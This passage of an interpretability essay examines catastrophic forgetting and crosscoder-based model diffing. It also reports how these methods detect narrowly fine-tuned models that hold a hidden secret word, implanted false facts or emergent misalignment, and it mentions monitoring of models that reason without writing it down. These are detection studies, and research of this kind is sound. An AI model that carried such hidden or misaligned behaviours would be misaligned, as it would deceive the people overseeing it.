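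(2*dγ*² − *σ*) *σ*.

The term −*σ*² is the feature's benefit, and 2*dγ*²*σ* is the extra damage that noise can do through it. With *d* = 100 and *γ* = 0.05, a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 4 and adds damage of 1, so it is worth learning. A feature of strength 0.2 lowers the loss by only 0.04 and adds damage of 0.1. Every feature improves the model before the noise is added, but weak ones like this make it worse afterwards.

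Real fine-tuning differs from random noise, and engineers can lower the learning rate for a fragile model, so Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate separately for each of their small models. With longer pretraining, the models still eventually predicted web text less well after fine-tuning on four of six tasks, and did worse on the new task itself in two. Springer and colleagues did not see this problem in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

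The length of pretraining may not be the only cause. Engineers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining, and *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) reports that this makes a model's loss more sensitive to weight changes. In SmolLM, another small language model, forgetting after fine-tuning rose suddenly when the pretraining learning rate began to fall, and the hidden features also drifted further. This could explain part of the result for OLMo-1B, whose checkpoints had different learning rates. It cannot fully explain the result for the small models, because Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero in all of them.

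Pretraining methods that favour less sensitive solutions reduce forgetting. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes such a method, which delayed the problem in models with 60 million parameters. Higher peak learning rates in pretraining also reduced forgetting, even when they made the pretrained model itself slightly worse. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning data greatly reduces forgetting. The paper also suggests that a small model trained on a very large dataset may have no spare capacity and so must overwrite old information to store anything new.

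Overwriting would erase what the model had learned, but most of these experiments measure only how well the model predicts text or answers questions. Palit and colleagues' old facts also seemed lost by that measure until the researchers edited the weights. Feature drift in SmolLM is more direct evidence of internal change, but features can drift without losing information. The results therefore show that longer pretraining can make abilities easier to disrupt, but not how much of the disruption is permanent.

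### A language model retrained on time series

Qwen3-0.6B is one of the clearest candidates for real forgetting because it got worse at predicting text after it learned to forecast time series. Its effective rank on text, averaged over all 28 layers, fell from about 165 to 25. Its average effective rank on time series fell much less, from about 50 to 27. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* concludes that the model catastrophically forgot directions specific to language.

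The new task did not require such broad changes. When the researchers froze the weights and trained only small, low-rank additions to the attention layers, the model kept most of its advantage over a random start, which needed 5.2 times as many steps to match it, compared with 6.8 times for full fine-tuning.

Neither the worse predictions nor the lower effective rank is enough to show that the language features are gone. To feed numbers to the model, the researchers divided the numbers' range into 1,024 bins and assigned the bins to the first 1,024 entries in the model's vocabulary, which already stood for pieces of text. Full fine-tuning could therefore have changed what those text tokens mean to the network and damaged its reading of text, even if the deeper layers were intact. In Luo and colleagues' model, too, French disappeared from the output long before it became hard to relearn.

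Restoring the original input and output vectors for those entries would show how much of the damage is in those vectors. Briefly retraining the model on text would test whether the rest of the network kept its language features. The network that the study trained on time series from random weights could serve as the control. If both networks learned text equally slowly, the language features would be gone.

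## Comparing features before and after fine-tuning

Researchers can use relearning to test whether a fine-tuned network has kept an ability, but they must first suspect which ability is at risk. A crosscoder, the sparse dictionary that several networks share, lets them search more widely. They train one on the base and fine-tuned models together and look for features that only one model seems to have. They call such comparisons model diffing.

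### Sorting features by decoder norm

Let ‖*d*_base‖ and ‖*d*_tuned‖ be the norms of a feature's directions in the two models. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, score each feature by its relative norm:

Δ = ½ [ 1 + (‖*d*_tuned‖ − ‖*d*_base‖) / max(‖*d*_tuned‖, ‖*d*_base‖) ].

They label a feature base-only if it scores at most 0.1, shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and tuned-only if it scores at least 0.9. Here are four invented examples.

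| Norm in base model | Norm in tuned model | Score | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.45 | Shared |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.025 | Base-only |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.975 | Tuned-only |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | None |

The score does not measure direction, so a shared feature may still have rotated during tuning. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) therefore also uses the angle between a feature's directions before and after tuning to separate shared features that tuning preserved, amplified or weakened from those it redirected.

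Minder and colleagues compared a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, with the same layer of its chat version. Their crosscoder had 73,728 features and used the sparsity penalty described earlier, known as an L1 penalty. It produced 53,569 shared features, 1,437 base-only ones and 3,176 tuned-only ones. Most of the tuned-only features turned out to exist in the base model too, so their number overstates how many concepts chat training introduced.

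### Why the sorting errs

The penalty charges for every bit of norm, so it can erase a feature from the model where the feature is weaker. Suppose a feature fires with an activation of 1, and its true strength in one model is *s*. The crosscoder then chooses the norm *n* that minimises

(*s* − *n*)² + *λn*,

which is *s* − *λ*/2, or zero if *s* is smaller than *λ*/2. With *λ* = 0.8, a strength of 1 in the tuned model gives a norm of 0.6, while a strength of 0.3 in the base model gives a norm of 0. The feature scores a perfect 1 for tuned-only, although the base model has it at 30% strength. The missing part ends up in the crosscoder's reconstruction error. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

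The crosscoder can also split one shared feature into a tuned-only entry and a base-only entry. If both models represent a concept along the same direction with norm 1, the penalty for a shared entry is *λ*(1 + 1). The penalty for the split pair is *λ*(1 + 0) + *λ*(0 + 1), which is the same, and the pair reconstructs both representations equally well. Splitting can even use fewer dictionary entries. If the models use the concept on partly different texts, representing this accurately takes three entries (one for the texts they have in common and one for each model's own), while the misleading split takes two. The Gemma crosscoder contained 109 pairs of a tuned-only and a base-only feature with nearly identical directions. About 60% of the pairs fired mainly on different texts, so in some cases tuning seems to have changed when the model uses a concept without changing its direction.

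To catch both errors, Minder and colleagues devised latent scaling. It takes the feature's direction from the tuned model and finds the multiple *β* that best explains the base model's representations *h*_base:

*β*_base = the *β* that minimises Σ ‖*β f*(*x*) *d*_tuned − *h*_base(*x*)‖².

They compute *β*_tuned in the same way and take the ratio *β*_base/*β*_tuned. In a simple case where the concept is either absent or present at a fixed strength, *β* is that strength times the probability that the concept is present when the feature fires. If the strength is the same in both models, and the concept is present every time the feature fires in the tuned model but 70% of the time in the base model, the ratio is 0.7. A feature that really is exclusive to the tuned model should have a ratio near 0.

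They also trained crosscoders with a different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest activations in each batch and sets the rest to zero. This rule doesn't penalize norms, so it doesn't push weak directions to zero. A split feature also takes up two of the limited number of kept activations instead of one. In the table, a tuned-only feature counts as false if its ratio is above 0.6.

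| Tuned model | Tuned-only, L1 | False | Tuned-only, BatchTopK | False |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 134 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 | 0 | 0 |

The cut-off of 0.6 is lenient. Only 13 of the 3,176 features from the L1 crosscoder for Gemma have a ratio below 0.2, compared with 301 of the 3,176 highest-scoring features from the BatchTopK crosscoder. So the BatchTopK crosscoder found more features that are close to exclusive, even though far fewer of its features passed the norm test.

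These features also affect the chat model's behaviour. The researchers added features to the base model's hidden state, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's. Over the first nine tokens of a response, the more exclusive half of the BatchTopK features closed 50% of the gap and the less exclusive half closed 6%. With the L1 crosscoder, ranking by norm did not identify the features with the most effect on the predictions. The tuned-only BatchTopK features included ones for several kinds of refusal, for false statements by the user and for questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% of the tuned-only features fired mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's.

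Minder and colleagues concentrated on tuned-only features, so claims that tuning removed a feature have had less scrutiny. The number of base-only features in Gemma fell from 1,437 with the L1 penalty to 5 with BatchTopK. They did not check the base-only features one by one, but I expect most of the apparent losses to be artefacts as well, since the L1 penalty applies to both models in the same way.

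Even with both corrections, a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that tuning created from an old one that now fires on different text. To control for this, Barez and colleagues describe taking a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model and training it further in stages: on the base model reading the fine-tuning data, on the tuned model reading the original data, and on the tuned model reading the fine-tuning data. Only features exclusive to the last combination are likely to come from the tuning. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) favors stage-wise training because a shared decoder would average away changes in a feature's direction. That objection doesn't apply to the crosscoders above, which share activations across models but have a separate decoder for each.

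### Small changes from narrow tuning

BatchTopK produced no false positives for the medical and reasoning models, but it also found no tuned-only features in them. Features compete for a limited number of places, which favours shared features. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared feature that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model is chosen over a tuned-only feature that lowers it by 1.0 in one. Narrow tuning has small, rare effects, so shared features can take nearly all the places. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) similarly argues that crosscoders are an indirect way to find a change because they learn to reconstruct both models' activations in full.

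Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term to the loss that targets the change itself. If *a* and *b* are the base and tuned models' representations, the term is

‖(*b* − *a*) − (*W*_tuned − *W*_base) *z*‖²,

where the two *W*s are the decoders and *z* contains only features from a reserved 80% of the dictionary. The other 20% are for shared structure and cannot contribute to this term, so they cannot absorb the difference. To make the difference easier to see, the researchers had each model answer 100,000 general prompts and ran all the answers through both models.

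The researchers tested the method on ten models whose narrow fine-tuning was known. Some had learned a false fact, such as that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F. One had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it, and another had learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad advice makes a model give harmful answers on other subjects. For each model, the researchers took the three features with the highest relative norm and tried steering with them, adding or subtracting each feature's direction in the hidden state while the model ran. In all ten models, at least one of these features controlled the trained behaviour. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders found such a feature in four or five models, and a version with designated shared features found one in six.

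The evidence is weakest for the model fine-tuned to like cats, where steering had little consistent effect unless the prompt asked about preferences. By default, the crosscoder's training text included the fine-tuning data, which gave the comparison a slight advantage, but leaving that data out did not change the results qualitatively.

Kassem and colleagues also ran their method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B, because a method designed to find small differences might find them where there are none. Every reserved feature had nearly the same norm in both copies, with relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, where 0.5 means equality. This control is valuable but easy to pass. A harder test would compare two models that differ only in some harmless tuning and check whether the top features look just as meaningful.

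Steering the base model with these features made it endorse the false baking advice and give misaligned answers. Kassem and colleagues infer that the misaligned capability was already there but inactive. I think that goes too far, because the experiment shows that the base model's later layers respond to the direction, not that the base model has a feature that ever uses it.

### Modelling the change in computation

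A crosscoder compares representations, which can differ in a late layer only because an earlier layer changed. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, instead modelled the change in what each feedforward block computes. They kept the tuned model's attention layers, put the base model's feedforward blocks back, and trained a small sparse network *T* beside each block so that

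base block(*x*) + *T*(*x*) ≈ tuned block(*x*).

Every feature of *T* describes part of the difference, so the features don't need to be sorted. Only 0.1 to 10 features were active per token, compared with the 20 to 200 typical when a dictionary has to reproduce a whole block.

The researchers applied this method to a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model and a version of it trained to write out long chains of reasoning. The base model's top prediction differed from the reasoning model's on 39.2% of tokens. Combining the reasoning model's attention layers with the base model's feedforward blocks reduced this to 28.5%. The sparsest adapter lowered it to 13.6% and the densest to 9.2%, close to the 8.5% they reached by retraining the feedforward blocks directly.

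A language model sorted the adapter's features into classes. About 48% looked like features found in any language model, such as those for punctuation, and 37% related to mathematics, science or code. Only 9% related to behavior distinctive of reasoning models. Removing this last group shortened the average response of 7,200 tokens by about 4,400 and lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. Removing the much larger general-language group lowered accuracy by 2.7 points but shortened responses by only 2,240 tokens.

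Hu and colleagues traced words of hesitation, such as "wait", to about 2.5% of the adapter's features. Removing these features cut the adapted model's responses to less than half their length, and accuracy did not fall on three of four benchmarks. Much of the computation behind the hesitation was already in the base model, which is consistent with fine-tuning changing the model only slightly. But adapter features are ambiguous, because a feature marks inputs on which the computation changed, and the change may be trivial, such as a block writing its old output in a slightly rotated direction.

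### Predicting side effects

*Reviving Your MNEME* (Kassem, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tried to predict the harmful side effects of fine-tuning from general text alone, for people who receive a tuned model without its training data. Its method, MNEME, trains a BatchTopK crosscoder and uses decoder norms or latent scaling to judge which features tuning strengthened or weakened. A language model then describes those features and assigns each a topic, and these topics are the predicted side effects.

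They first applied the method to three models after unlearning, a kind of fine-tuning meant to remove knowledge, here about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the subjects in which the model's exam scores had dropped. The results section gives accuracies of 92% to 98%, compared with 47% for random choice, but the abstract gives "up to 95%". On a model with emergent misalignment, the method identified only 63% of the affected subjects in a harder exam. For that model's harmful behaviours, the paper gives an accuracy of 68% in one place and 50% in another. The method clearly beats guessing, but I wouldn't rely on the exact figures.

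Retraining on text that strongly activated the affected features partly reversed the damage. The experiment lacked the control network that a relearning test needs, so this result is weak evidence about forgetting.

### What the dictionary leaves out

All these methods except the adapters look for differences among the features of a dictionary that reconstructs the representations imperfectly. The BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma explained about 88% of the variance. The argument about effective rank implies that the other 12% could still matter a great deal, and Minder and colleagues measured how much. They combined the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's reconstruction error and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. They also tried the chat model's reconstruction with the base model's error.

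Over full responses, the chat model's error brought predictions slightly closer to the chat model's own than its reconstruction did. Over the first nine tokens, the reconstruction did more than twice as well as the error. The dictionary therefore captured how a chat response begins much better than how it continues. Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that the errors of ordinary sparse autoencoders also affect a model's output. A feature that disappears from the dictionary after tuning may thus remain in the error, where a search of the dictionary would miss it.

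### Features that depend on the seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries that differed only in their random starting weights. They found the best pairing of features between the two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, 42% of features were shared on one layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% on Llama 3 8B with 131,000 features. Even with nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the others, and many of these had clear interpretations.

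Dictionaries with an L1 penalty were more consistent between seeds than those with TopK, a close relative of BatchTopK. Using BatchTopK to remove false tuned-only features, as described above, may therefore make the remaining ones more dependent on the seed. Training one crosscoder on both models does not remove the problem, because the crosscoder has its own seed.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give the best reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, but most features recurred in nearly every run or in almost none. The 75% average isn't directly comparable with the 42%, because they compared only decoder directions and allowed several features to match the same one. The unstable features fired less often and tended to respond to fragments of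 words or punctuation. Switching them off did much less damage to the model's predictions than switching off stable features, even when four times as many were switched off.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different dictionaries occupied similar subspaces. They conclude that dictionaries often divide the same region differently, which would make the region real but the individual features partly arbitrary. This finding is less useful for studying narrow fine-tuning, where the features of interest are often rare.

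### Plausible features in random networks

A clear description of a feature is weak evidence that the network learned it. Heap and colleagues (2025), cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, showed that sparse autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights can also yield features with plausible automatic descriptions. The random network had learned nothing, so any structure in those features must come from the text or the method. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with the autoencoder's dictionary of feature directions. When researchers kept these directions close to their random starting values, the dictionary scored nearly as well as a fully trained one on several standard evaluations.

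Dictionaries also do not reliably beat simpler tools. Kantamneni and colleagues reported in 2025 that probes built on dictionary features did not consistently improve on plain probes of the raw activations, even in conditions meant to favour the dictionary, such as scarce or mislabelled data. Delta-Crosscoder has been compared with the Activation Difference Lens, which uses no dictionary and has an AI agent investigate the tuned model interactively. The two methods scored about the same on false facts and misalignment, but the Activation Difference Lens did better on the model tuned to express a preference for cats.

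Defenders of dictionaries can answer that a dictionary can suggest properties nobody thought to probe for. Shi and colleagues accept that dictionary features are useful for detection and intervention in particular settings. They grade claims by the evidence behind them, with probes near the bottom and interventions near the top.

After fine-tuning, a model may give a new answer because its output layer changed, even if it learned no new features. This is the possibility that He and colleagues raised for early checkpoints.

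| Claim | Control it needs |
| --- | --- |
| The base model lacks this feature | Latent scaling on the base model, including the crosscoder's error, and a probe for the same property |
| Tuning created the feature | Stage-wise dictionaries that separate the effect of the model from that of the text |
| The tuned model has lost the feature | Latent scaling with the models reversed, a probe on the full representation, and relearning against a network that never had the ability |
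| A new answer comes from a new feature | Exchanging the two models' output layers |
| The feature causes a behaviour | Steering or removal, compared with equally large changes along other directions |
| The description is right | Unseen examples, and the same procedure on a random network |
| The feature is a real unit of the model | Several crosscoders with different seeds |

No study described here applied all the controls relevant to its claims. The claim that a model has lost a feature is the hardest to support, because a feature can be missing from the dictionary for many reasons unrelated to the model.

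### How practitioners weigh the evidence

Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not as a complete list of the features the model uses. Large interpretability teams have moved in the same direction. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. Neel Nanda, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels are among the co-authors. Nanda and Chughtai had worked on the corrections to the crosscoder, and Engels had studied reconstruction error.

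Anthropic's team followed a year later, when Jack Lindsey, lead author of the paper that introduced crosscoders, published its new plans in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3, 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. The team now favours work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has found it easier to translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic uses such tools in its monitoring, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

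The change is only partly due to how well dictionaries work. Lindsey also cites a growing need to investigate why models misbehave, and a concern that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Those investigations often depend on knowing what a model represented when it acted, and even an incomplete dictionary can suggest a hypothesis about this that other methods can test.
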